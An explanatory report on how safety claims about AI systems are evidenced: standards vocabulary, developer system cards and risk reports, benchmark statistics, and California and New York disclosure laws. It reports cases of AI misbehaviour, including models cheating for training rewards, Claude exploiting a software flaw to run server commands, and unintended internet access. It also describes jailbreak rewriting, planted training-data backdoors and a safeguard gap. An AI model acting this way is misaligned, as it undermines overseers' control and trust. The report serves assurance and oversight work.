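# What evidence supports safety claims for AI systems: documentation, testing, audit, certification and conformity assessment

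## What is a safety claim, and who can vouch for it?

A safety claim is a statement that an AI system, in a given use and under given conditions, keeps the risk of a particular harm below some level. Developers make such claims when they release a model, hospitals and vehicle operators rely on them when they buy a system, and regulators ask for them before or after a system reaches the market. The evidence includes the developer's own documents and test results, studies of the system in use, certificates and outside audits.

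Most of the vocabulary is older than AI and was developed for machinery, electrical goods and medical devices. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) maintain it. The outside checking that goes with this vocabulary has been slower to reach AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AI systems face less rigorous third-party scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

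### Harm, hazard and risk

Suppose a chatbot, version 2.1, asks adults about their symptoms and advises them to call an ambulance, see a doctor within a few days, or stay at home and rest.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft standards, usually called Guide 51, gives the basic definitions. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Wrong advice from the chatbot is a hazard, and the death of a patient who follows it and stays at home with a heart attack is a harm. A hazard can lead to harm through a hazardous situation, in which somebody is exposed to the hazard (a man with chest pain opens the chatbot), and a hazardous event, which can cause harm (the chatbot advises him to rest).

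Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The EU's AI Act defines it in nearly the same words, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Guide 51 splits the probability into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of the hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Made-up numbers show why the split matters. Suppose adults hold a million conversations with the chatbot in a year, and 1,000 of these concern a real emergency. The chatbot misses 20 of the emergencies, or 2%. Half of those 20 patients call an ambulance anyway, because they or a relative distrust the advice. Of the ten who stay at home, two die or suffer lasting damage that prompt treatment would have prevented. The risk is then two severe harms per million conversations.

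Only the 2% describes the chatbot's answers. The other numbers depend on who uses it, how they react and what happens to them afterwards. If a clinic gave the same chatbot to a group with ten times as many emergencies, and nothing else changed, the risk would be ten times as high.

Protective measures reduce a risk but seldom remove it. Suppose the developer adds a rule that any mention of chest pain leads to advice to call an ambulance, and missed emergencies fall from 20 to 8. The risk that remains is the residual risk. Guide 51 calls the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values, the tolerable risk. ISO/IEC say that this level can depend on factors such as what is technically achievable, what the product has to do and what protection costs, and that it should be reviewed as technology improves. A study can estimate the chatbot's residual risk,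 but somebody has to decide what level is tolerable. Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe product can still carry some risk.

The chest-pain rule also illustrates the guide's warning that a measure against one risk can create another that nobody would tolerate. Many people with heartburn will call ambulances, and somebody else will wait longer for one. Makers must consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, for instance a parent entering a baby's symptoms into a chatbot meant for adults. Few or no recorded accidents do not necessarily imply a low risk. When a patient dies at home, for example, the family may never connect the death with a chatbot conversation.

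### The parts of a testable claim

"The chatbot is low-risk" is hard to test because it is unclear what finding would contradict it. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), a vocabulary for people who build and assess software, defines a claim more strictly, as a true-or-false statement. The statement sets limits on the value of a precisely defined property and on the uncertainty about that value, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Under this definition, a safety claim about an AI system has seven parts.

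| Part | For the chatbot |
|---|---|
| System and version | Version 2.1, with the chest-pain rule switched on |
| Use | Advising adults whether to seek care for new symptoms |
| Conditions | At home, in English, with no nurse reading along |
| Harm | Death or lasting damage after a patient with an emergency followed advice to stay at home |
| Threshold | At most one case per million conversations |
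| Period | Twelve months from release, or until the developer changes the model |
| Confidence | 95% |

Safety claims most often leave out the system's version, the period the claim covers and the level of confidence. The version and period matter because a developer can replace the underlying model overnight without changing what the user sees on screen. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions and conditions on which their findings depend, and the findings to lapse when the assumptions fail.

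Confidence and the threshold are different, though easy to confuse. Suppose one trial follows 1,000 conversations and another follows ten million, and the harm appears in neither. Only the larger trial supports the claim, because the smaller one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost three per thousand, which is thousands of times the threshold in the table.

Under ISO/IEC 17029, a standard for bodies that check claims professionally, a claim should also be clearly identifiable and open to consistent evaluation, according to *claim*, a dictionary entry from the Serbian standards institute (ISS). "Gives good advice" would fail, because two competent doctors could read the same conversations and disagree about whether it was true.

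### Six claims about one chatbot

The chatbot's developer, or somebody speaking for it, might make any of these claims, in rising order of how much they promise:

1. **The developer has documented its tests.** It has written down how it tested version 2.1 and what it found.
2. **The chatbot passed a fixed test set.** Given 1,000 written emergency cases, it advised emergency care in 980, and the pass mark was 980.
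3. **Outsiders got the same result.** A university hospital ran the same version on emergency cases that it had picked itself and also measured 98%.
4. **It works for real patients.** Adults who consult it at home during an emergency get the right advice, understand it and act on it.
5. **It conforms to a standard.** The chatbot, or the company behind it, meets the requirements in a named document.
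6. **It is safe.**

The claim about documentation would be true even if the chatbot had failed every test, provided the developer wrote the failures down. The claim about the fixed test set includes a version and a threshold, but the threshold measures correct answers to 1,000 texts rather than harm to patients. Having the hospital pick its own cases removes the suspicion that the developer chose easy ones, but the cases are still written. Only evidence from real patients reflects exposure and avoidance, the factors that made up most of the arithmetic above.

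Conformity to a standard is high on the list because buyers tend to infer a lot from it, but it need not imply any of the claims before it. For example, a chatbot can conform to a record-keeping standard and still give poor advice.

The claim "It is safe" states none of the seven parts, so listeners fill them in themselves. A patient may take it to mean that the chatbot is never wrong, while the developer means that it misses fewer emergencies than a telephone helpline. ISO/IEC advise drafters to replace the word "safe" with the objective wherever possible, for example by writing "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". A developer who followed that advice would write something close to the table.

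### First, second and third parties

The terms for who checks a claim come from ISO/IEC's vocabulary *Conformity assessment* (2020), also known as ISO/IEC 17000. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that something fulfils specified requirements. It can apply to a product, a process, a set of data, a claim, a person or an organisation.

A first-party assessment is done by the person or organization that provides what is being assessed, or that is itself being assessed. For the chatbot, that means the developer, though under the vocabulary owners, investors and promoters are also first parties. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest, such as a hospital chain considering buying the chatbot. Consumer groups are also second parties, as are regulators who enforce product law on the public's behalf. A third-party assessment is done by someone who is independent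 of the provider and has no user interest.

Whether an assessment is first-party depends on who controls it, even if someone else's name is on the report. If a developer hires a consultant to audit its chatbot and directs the work, the audit is still first-party. This is relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Brundage and colleagues report that when outside assessors work with non-public information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. With enough such influence, an assessment that both sides call third-party would count as first-party under the ISO/IEC definition.

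ISO/IEC also distinguish independence, which is freedom from another's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. Staff at a laboratory that no developer controls may still hope for a developer's next contract, and an engineer employed by the developer may be completely fair. Outsiders can look up who owns a laboratory, but it is much harder for them to find out what result its staff want.

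### From test to certificate

In ISO/IEC 17000, testing means determining one or more characteristics of a thing by a set procedure, such as running the 1,000 cases and counting the results. Inspection means examining the thing and judging whether it conforms, using professional judgement where the requirements are general. For example, a physician might read the chatbot's warning screens and decide whether a frightened patient would understand them. In an audit, the assessor gathers information and evaluates how far the thing fulfils requirements fixed beforehand. If the developer requires a doctor to review every complaint within a week, an auditor might check the complaints log to see whether doctors have done so.

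Verification and validation are more confusing terms, because two communities use them differently. For ISO/IEC, verification confirms that a claim is truthful and suits claims about the past, such as that the chatbot scored 98% in March. Validation confirms that a claim is plausible for a specific intended use and suits claims about the future, such as that the chatbot will do its job in rural clinics next year. Engineers more commonly use verification to mean checking whether a system meets its specification, and validation to mean checking whether a system that meets the specification also meets people's needs. A chatbot could meet its specification fully and still fail patients if the specification omitted strokes. ISO/IEC/IEEE say that assurance, meaning grounds for justified confidence, can concern either of these questions. The phrase "independent validation" follows the engineers'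 usage and means a test of whether a system does its job, run by people other than its developer on data the developer did not choose.

These activities lead to a certificate only after somebody reviews the results, decides whether they demonstrate conformity, and issues a statement, a step that ISO/IEC call attestation. The statement is a declaration if the developer issues it and a certification if a third party does. "Self-certified" is therefore a contradiction in these terms, and a reader should take it to mean "declared". The vocabulary has no word for a second-party statement. Declarations and certifications both convey an assurance, but neither by itself gives the buyer a contractual or legal guarantee.

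Accreditation is a third-party attestation that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in carrying out particular tasks, according to Gaia-X's *Accreditation*, a glossary entry from a European data-infrastructure association that draws on ISO/IEC 17000. In the EU, a national accreditation body issues it. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report by the European standards bodies, sets out five levels, from the rules for accreditation bodies at level 1 to the product, service or organisation under assessment at level 5. The accreditation body examines the certifier, the certifier examines the chatbot or its maker, and the patient is supposed to be able to rely on both. An accredited certifier may be a good one, but its accreditation contains no finding about any chatbot.

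### Following a process and doing the job

A safety claim can be about the developer's process or about the system itself. "The developer followed its testing procedure" describes what people did, while "The chatbot misses at most 2% of emergencies" describes how the software performs. Either can be true without the other. A careful team can follow every step and still ship a chatbot that fails with patients who describe their pain in slang, and a careless team can happen to ship one that stays within the 2% limit.

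ISO 22000 is a standard for how a company manages food safety, and certifiers issue certificates against it. *Expected outcomes for certification to ISO 22000*, a joint statement by ISO and the International Accreditation Forum, lists the limits of such a certificate. It does not mean that the company's products are certified, that the company will never have to recall one, or that the certifier has verified full compliance with the law.

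There is nevertheless a serious case for assessing a maker's process, especially for software. A CEN-CENELEC report describes how notified bodies, the assessors that EU member states designate, treated medical software under the EU's earlier device rules. They expected makers to run a full quality system and submit it for assessment, reasoning that nobody can test software exhaustively. The report concludes that the only way to ensure the safety and performance of such devices is to assess whether the maker uses state-of-the-art processes to develop them and monitor them after sale.

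Testing the chatbot is certainly incomplete, since patients can describe chest pain in endless ways and any test covers only a few. Test results therefore need support, but it doesn't follow that a good process yields a good chatbot. That conclusion also requires a reason to believe that the process catches the errors that hurt patients. An assessor can check whether it does, for example by planting known faults in a trial version and counting how many the developer's review finds.

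## What can a developer's own documentation show?

Most people outside a company cannot plant faults in its software or test it in other ways, so they have to start from the developer's documentation, which is now extensive for frontier models.

### What developers publish

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short summary of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Developers still attach model cards to models that anyone can download, for example on the hosting platform Hugging Face. For their flagship models, large companies now publish much longer documents, usually called system cards, which describe the model at release, the safeguards around it and the tests the company ran beforehand. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared the documents for five frontier models of that year. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most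 extensive safety sections, covering biological risk, cyberattacks, deception and flattery, as well as attacks by several outside testing teams. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 described the system as a whole in the most detail, including whether the model cheats to earn its training rewards.

A safety framework is a standing policy that covers a developer's future models as well as its current ones. In it, the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, commits to testing whether a model has crossed them, and states what it will do if so. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) reports that twelve developers have published such frameworks since the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework.

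Risk reports are newer, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the current version of the company's policy. Anthropic planned to issue one every three to six months. A risk report covers all of the company's models, including those that only its staff use, assesses the safeguards, and rates each catastrophic risk, for example as "very low". The August edition, Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026), presents its argument about misaligned models as a chain of numbered claims. Between these reports, the company publishes accounts of individual problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for instance, describes Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server.

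### What a document can settle

Suppose the developer of the medical chatbot publishes a system card. The card contains a policy that a doctor reviews every complaint within a week, the results of a March test on 1,000 written emergency cases, and a warning that the chatbot does badly when patients use slang.

Publication alone shows that the policy exists and that the developer disclosed the slang problem. The card is also good evidence that the test took place, particularly if it gives the date, the version and the cases, because an invented test would be easy to expose. The documents do not show whether doctors review the complaints or whether the chest-pain rule protects patients, because both depend on what people and software do after the documents are written.

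A document cannot show that its author left out nothing unfavourable. A reader cannot tell a complete system card from one with the worst result deleted. A promise that the card is complete does not help, because a developer who had deleted a result could make the same promise.

### A safeguard that did not run everywhere

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its more capable models with classifiers, separate programs that block help with biological weapons. In the February risk report, Anthropic wrote that these classifiers "monitor model inputs and outputs in real time" and listed the exceptions. A life-sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a government product for people with security clearances was exempt. All other exemptions covered "a few hundred total users". Anthropic rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

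The list of exceptions was badly incomplete. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports Anthropic's August disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped even an unsophisticated attacker. A software flag meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find suspicious conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

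The February report did contain evidence about the classifiers. Anthropic ran a bounty programme with more than 100 active hackers a month and paid up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the classifiers on a whole range of questions. It also sent identical test prompts to its models on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own platform, and checked that all three blocked the same content. These are reasonable tests of how hard it is to get past a classifier, but they could all succeed even if other traffic was never screened by one.

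Anthropic had a process for that problem too. In February it wrote that it periodically inventoried its deployed models across different "surfaces", the routes by which people reach them, to check whether its safeguards still applied. In August it acknowledged that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The February claim therefore misstated its conditions, one of the seven parts of a testable claim, and better results from the bounty programme would not have corrected the error.

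After learning of the gap, Anthropic had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, plus 30 of the test transcripts chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmful or a harmless purpose. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. That conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5, because reading the flagged transcripts cannot show how many harmful ones the model missed. The company nevertheless changed its verdict for February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that similar undiscovered problems were now more likely.

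### What self-disclosure is worth

The public knows about the gap because Anthropic described it in its own report. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the August edition, credits the company with revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. The episode is a point in favour of detailed documents. Anthropic had to correct its statement about "a few hundred total users" when it turned out to be false, but a claim as vague as "we have strong safeguards" would have left it nothing specific to correct.

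However, anyone who relied on the February report in March had a precise but false description of the safeguard, and nothing in the text suggested it was wrong. The correction came six months after publication, and it depended on the developer finding the fault and then choosing to describe it. Mowshowitz's favourable opinion depends on the presumption that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it", which a reader of the report cannot check.

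Developers also cannot document what they have not noticed. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. The company discovered this only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the August draft's section on misalignment for misrepresentations, omissions and excessive redactions. The model's review, which took 24 minutes, described the section as candid and largely faithful, but one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for removing an incident it considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. These criticisms, which Anthropic published, show at least one important omission, but a review by the developer's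 own product is still a first-party assessment. The outside reviewers at the evaluation group METR had less information. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it redacted nothing.

### How much developers disclose

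*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Thirty-four indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information.

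The average score was just under 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Part of the fall may come from a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, notes that the researchers set stricter criteria for several indicators. But some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

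Companies tend to publish the results of their risk tests, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues also found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a high score reflects the model's capability or its training on the test material.

Mamirov and colleagues used a cheaper method, at a total cost of less than $3. Their software searched the web for public documentation on 50 models, and three language models voted on whether each topic was covered in detail, only mentioned or absent. Safety tests and critical risks made up 45% of the total score. The gaps were largest on deception, where the 50 models together lost 148 of a possible 200 points. They lost 124 of 200 on hallucinations and 116 of 200 on child safety.

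xAI, which came joint last in the Stanford index, was among the leaders here with about 80%. The two studies did not necessarily score the same xAI models, but a larger reason is probably that they asked different things. The index gives a third of its points to data, computing power and other inputs, about which companies are most secretive, while Mamirov and colleagues gave most weight to safety topics. A transparency score therefore means little without its list of questions. Nor does either score measure safety. A developer earns the index's point for risk evaluation by testing for risks before release and publishing the results, whatever the results are.

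Documentation is patchier for models that anyone can download. Mamirov and colleagues also examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face and found that over 90% described the model's architecture, but only about 65% addressed safety evaluation, often superficially. They counted 947 different section titles, including 97 for usage information, which makes the cards very laborious to compare. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found almost no relationship between a model's popularity and the quality of its card, and that whether a card mentioned safety depended mostly on who had developed the model.

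### Promises that change

Developers also revise their safety frameworks, and their own accounts of the revisions can omit material changes. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven developers and checked whether the developer's announcement or changelog described what had changed. Eight of the revisions came with an announcement or changelog, and these eight contained 392 material changes. For 118 of the changes (30%), the developer's account gave no indication of the change. For another 134 (34%), it named only the commitment or its general type, without giving the substance or direction of the change.

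Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Developers did not clearly identify 70% of these changes in their announcements, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. For example, Google DeepMind had set one threshold at a model that could "substantially" accelerate AI research, "e.g. 2x". The new version dropped the number, and the announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

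Zhu does not infer that companies hide these changes on purpose. The figures are also somewhat uncertain because language models did the first coding and the reliability checks, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. The coders disagreed most about whether an announcement was partial or full, so the 30% is more reliable than the combined 64%. Anyone relying on a framework would benefit from keeping a copy of the version in force and comparing it with the next one. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing marked-up texts for most of its revisions, though not for the largest.

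### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made some of this documentation mandatory. Frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the framework must cover how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, its cybersecurity and its internal governance. The company must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new text with a justification. Zhu points out that a justification explains why a framework changed but need not list every change.

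These large developers must also publish transparency reports. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the reports must include the results of catastrophic-risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part. A system card with this information meets the requirement. Smaller frontier developers must publish a less detailed report. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. The public does not see assessments of models in internal use. Large developers send summaries of these assessments to a state office, which keeps them confidential, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

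SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum civil penalty of $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. According to the legislature's analysis, statements are exempt if they were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. The law therefore penalizes deception and carelessness more than error. For example, a developer that wrongly but reasonably believed its classifiers ran everywhere could say so without penalty.

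New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue threshold and also requires large developers to publish their safety protocols. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), they must also have a current disclosure statement on file to operate in the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists grounds that include failing to publish a required document, making a prohibited false statement and not following one's own framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that a March 2026 amendment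 lowered the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million.

For the smallest company in this class, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so the fine is a weak deterrent, though a public finding that the company misled people about catastrophic risk might hurt it more. Penalising a developer for breaking its own framework gives the document some force, but it also gives the developer a reason to write vague commitments, or to loosen a commitment before breaking it. The attorney general can act on a false statement only after learning of it. Neither state requires an independent audit that might uncover one, though Illinois will from 2028.

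## What can be learned from a fixed set of data, tests or logs?

An investigator can check a developer's statement about an AI system against the underlying records. These are mainly the texts and images used to train the model, the prompts used to test it, and the logs of what it did. Each is a corpus, a fixed collection that two people can examine separately before comparing their findings. It is harder to draw conclusions about what they haven't examined, such as training documents nobody read, logs nobody searched, or the questions real patients ask.

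### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a tester gives the medical chatbot *n* emergency cases and it handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate is *p*, it has a chance of 1 − p of getting any one case right, and a chance of (1 − p)^n of getting them all right. With a failure rate of 1% and 1,000 cases, that chance is less than 0.01%, so a tester who sees 1,000 correct answers can confidently rule out a rate as high as 1%. The highest rate that the tester cannot rule out at 95% confidence is the one that would produce a clean result exactly 5% of the time:

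(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than a few dozen cases this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials without a failure | The true failure rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.075% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

To support a claim that the chatbot causes at most one severe harm per million conversations, the developer therefore needs about three million conversations without one. If one harm occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 4.7 million conversations instead.

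The 95% describes the method. A system whose true failure rate is above the bound will produce a clean result at most 5% of the time. The 95% is not the probability that this chatbot's failure rate is below the bound, which would also depend on what the tester knew about the chatbot beforehand.

The formula holds only if the trials are independent. If a tester makes 1,000 cases by rewording 50 originals, the evidence may be closer to that of 50 trials, with a bound near 6% rather than 0.3%. The tester must also draw the trials at random from the situations the claim covers. If patients write in slang and the test cases are in textbook English, the bound applies only to textbook English. Somebody also has to recognise every failure. If a checker catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n. The same arithmetic and assumptions apply to miles driven or prescriptions written.

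### Sampling the training data

A Chinese national standard for generative AI services, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), includes a sampling rule. The standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the country's cybersecurity standards committee.

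For each type of training data, such as text or images, an assessor draws at least 4,000 items at random for people to check, and at least 96% must pass. Software, such as keyword lists or classifiers, checks at least 10% of all the data, and at least 98% of that must pass. An item fails if it contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, which covers 29 risks. Many of these, such as promoting terrorism or violating privacy, would count as hazards almost anywhere. Others, such as harming the national image, are political, so the pass rate partly measures how acceptable the data is to the Chinese state.

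Even if all 4,000 sampled documents are clean, which is far better than the standard requires, bad documents could still make up 0.075% of the training data. In a collection of 10 billion documents, that is 7.5 million. The bound on the rate does not depend on the size of the collection, so a sample of 4,000 is useful even for a collection of 10 billion. But the number of bad documents that may remain grows with the collection.

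A dataset that barely passes could contain many more bad documents. A sample of 4,000 can pass with up to 160 bad items, or 4%, and 4% of 10 billion documents is 400 million. Because of sampling error, the true share could be as high as about 4.5%.

The software check would cover a billion of these documents, so it would have almost no sampling error, but the software's own mistakes would still matter. A filter that catches only half of the bad items would give a pass rate of 98% for data that careful readers would score at 96%. The higher pass mark for software therefore does not guarantee cleaner data.

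Neither check is good at finding a few planted documents. If an attacker hid 500 among the 10 billion, a random sample of 4,000 would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of including one, and a keyword filter might not catch it. To address this, the standard separately requires developers to inspect their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. It also requires samples from each source, such as a website, before and after collection, and excludes any source where more than 5% of the content is bad. Checking each source helps if bad documents cluster on a few sites.

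Even perfectly clean training data would not show that a model behaves well, because a chatbot can invent bad medical advice that appeared nowhere in the data. The standard therefore also requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's output must be free of the listed risks. For medical information services, these risks include grossly inaccurate content, but the bank needs only 20 questions on that. Even if a chatbot answers all 20 correctly, its failure rate could be as high as 14%. The overall pass mark allows 200 failures in 2,000 questions, so a chatbot could get all 20 wrong and still meet it.

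### How AILuminate grades a chatbot

AILuminate is a widely used set of safety tests from MLCommons, a non-profit association. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the first full version, which covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy and weapons of mass destruction. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the official test consists of 12,000 hidden prompts per language, 1,000 for each hazard. Another 12,000 are public, for practice.

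The chatbot answers each prompt, and a jury of several language models judges whether each answer violates the benchmark's rules. MLCommons keeps the details of the jury secret. A developer who had the jury could use it to filter the chatbot's answers and get a perfect score even if the system weren't perfectly safe.

The score is the percentage of violating answers. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold. The others depend on a reference score, which MLCommons takes from the two best-scoring small models with openly available weights, using the worse of their two results. Suppose the reference score is 2%, or 240 violating answers out of 12,000. The grades then work out like this:

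| Grade | Rule | Violating answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times the reference rate | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* reports that no system earned an Excellent in version 1.0. A chatbot graded Good is about as safe as the reference on these prompts. If the small open models improve, the same chatbot can drop a grade without changing. The grades therefore help a buyer compare products, but they do not show whether any product keeps the risk at a tolerable level.

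Each single-hazard grade is based on 1,000 prompts. Even if a chatbot gave no violating answers and the prompts were a random sample of what users ask, the result would only show that its failure rate is below 0.3%, which is three times the threshold for an Excellent grade.

MLCommons writes that a good grade means a system is "relatively safe, not that it is risk free", and Ghosh and colleagues list the limits in detail, several of which matter for a medical chatbot. The benchmark does not test for inaccurate medical advice. It has a category for specialised advice, but MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines a violation there mainly as advice without a disclaimer. A chatbot that told a man with a heart attack to rest, and added that it was not a doctor, might well pass. Each test consists of one prompt and one answer, so the benchmark misses errors that appear only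 when a patient explains the problem over several messages. A chatbot that refused to answer anything could get a top grade, because usefulness does not affect the grade. If the developer changes the model, its instructions or its filters, MLCommons considers it a different system and the old grade no longer applies.

Ghosh and colleagues think the jury is the largest source of error. They designed it to miss as few violating answers as possible, so it wrongly flags many harmless ones. It judges the reference models just as strictly, so much of the error cancels out when a system is compared with them. Even so, a system's margin of error can span more than one grade.

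The prompts imitate naive or moderately skilled users, and experts can do much more damage. In a preliminary study for MLCommons, the company PRISM Eval used software that rewrites a prompt repeatedly until it works, and the prompts' effectiveness rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. MLCommons later built a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, and none of the 39 models it tested did as well under attack as on the ordinary safety test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that frontier models rated Good or Very Good also did worse under attack.

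### Whether safety tests measure safety

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. If a benchmark lacks it, a high score "may be irrelevant or even misleading", according to *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks for language models.

Researchers cannot observe "safety" directly, as they can a person's height, so they have to check validity through patterns in the scores. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two such checks, which go back to psychology in the 1950s. Convergent validity means that tests of the same thing agree. For instance, a model that does better than average on one mathematics benchmark should also do so on another. Discriminant validity means that tests of different things can be told apart by their scores. A common mathematical model treats a system's score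 on benchmark j as a weighted sum of a few hidden traits f, plus an error e that is specific to the benchmark:

score_j = w_j1 f_1 + w_j2 f_2 + … + e_j

Researchers estimate the weights from the scores of many models on many benchmarks. A good safety benchmark would have a large weight on safety and a small one on general capability.

Existing safety benchmarks often fail both checks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites work by Ren and colleagues, who found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A more capable model may look safer only because it understands the questions better. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Gringras, in which a model's result on one safety benchmark barely predicted its results on others. Most of the variation came from the particular pairing of model and benchmark.

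These findings seem to conflict, because tests that all measure capability should agree with each other. The findings may differ because they come from different sets of models. Among models of similar capability, capability explains little of the difference in scores, and the peculiarities of each benchmark explain most of it. In either case, safety scores from different benchmarks cannot be used to compare two chatbots.

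*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which applied the two checks to 56 benchmarks, also reports that safety benchmarks don't fully measure the concepts they are named after. It raises the concern that people could use this finding to argue against safety testing altogether. That would be the wrong conclusion for the chatbot, because a test needs much less validity for a bad result to be useful than for a good one. A test that finds the chatbot missing heart attacks is informative even if it tells us little about other hazards.

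Small changes in the wording of a question can affect a model's answer more than the choice of model does. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested whether 17 text models and six speech models would disclose that they were AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. The institute used questions written by people, and it warns that narrow sets of artificial questions give a misleading picture. If a tester writes 1,000 prompts in one style, the sample represents little beyond that style.

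*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends that designers borrow from established risk management, for example by mapping what a benchmark cannot measure and by using probabilities. For the chatbot, that would mean estimating how often wrong answers lead to harm, as well as reporting that 98% of answers are correct.

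### When the questions leak

A test also loses much of its value if the model has seen the questions during training. Researchers call this contamination. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. A developer's web crawler may copy the benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Question-and-answer datasets used for fine-tuning may contain similar items. Some developers also include test questions on purpose, to rank higher on a leaderboard. Deleting exact copies is not enough, because paraphrases and translations remain.

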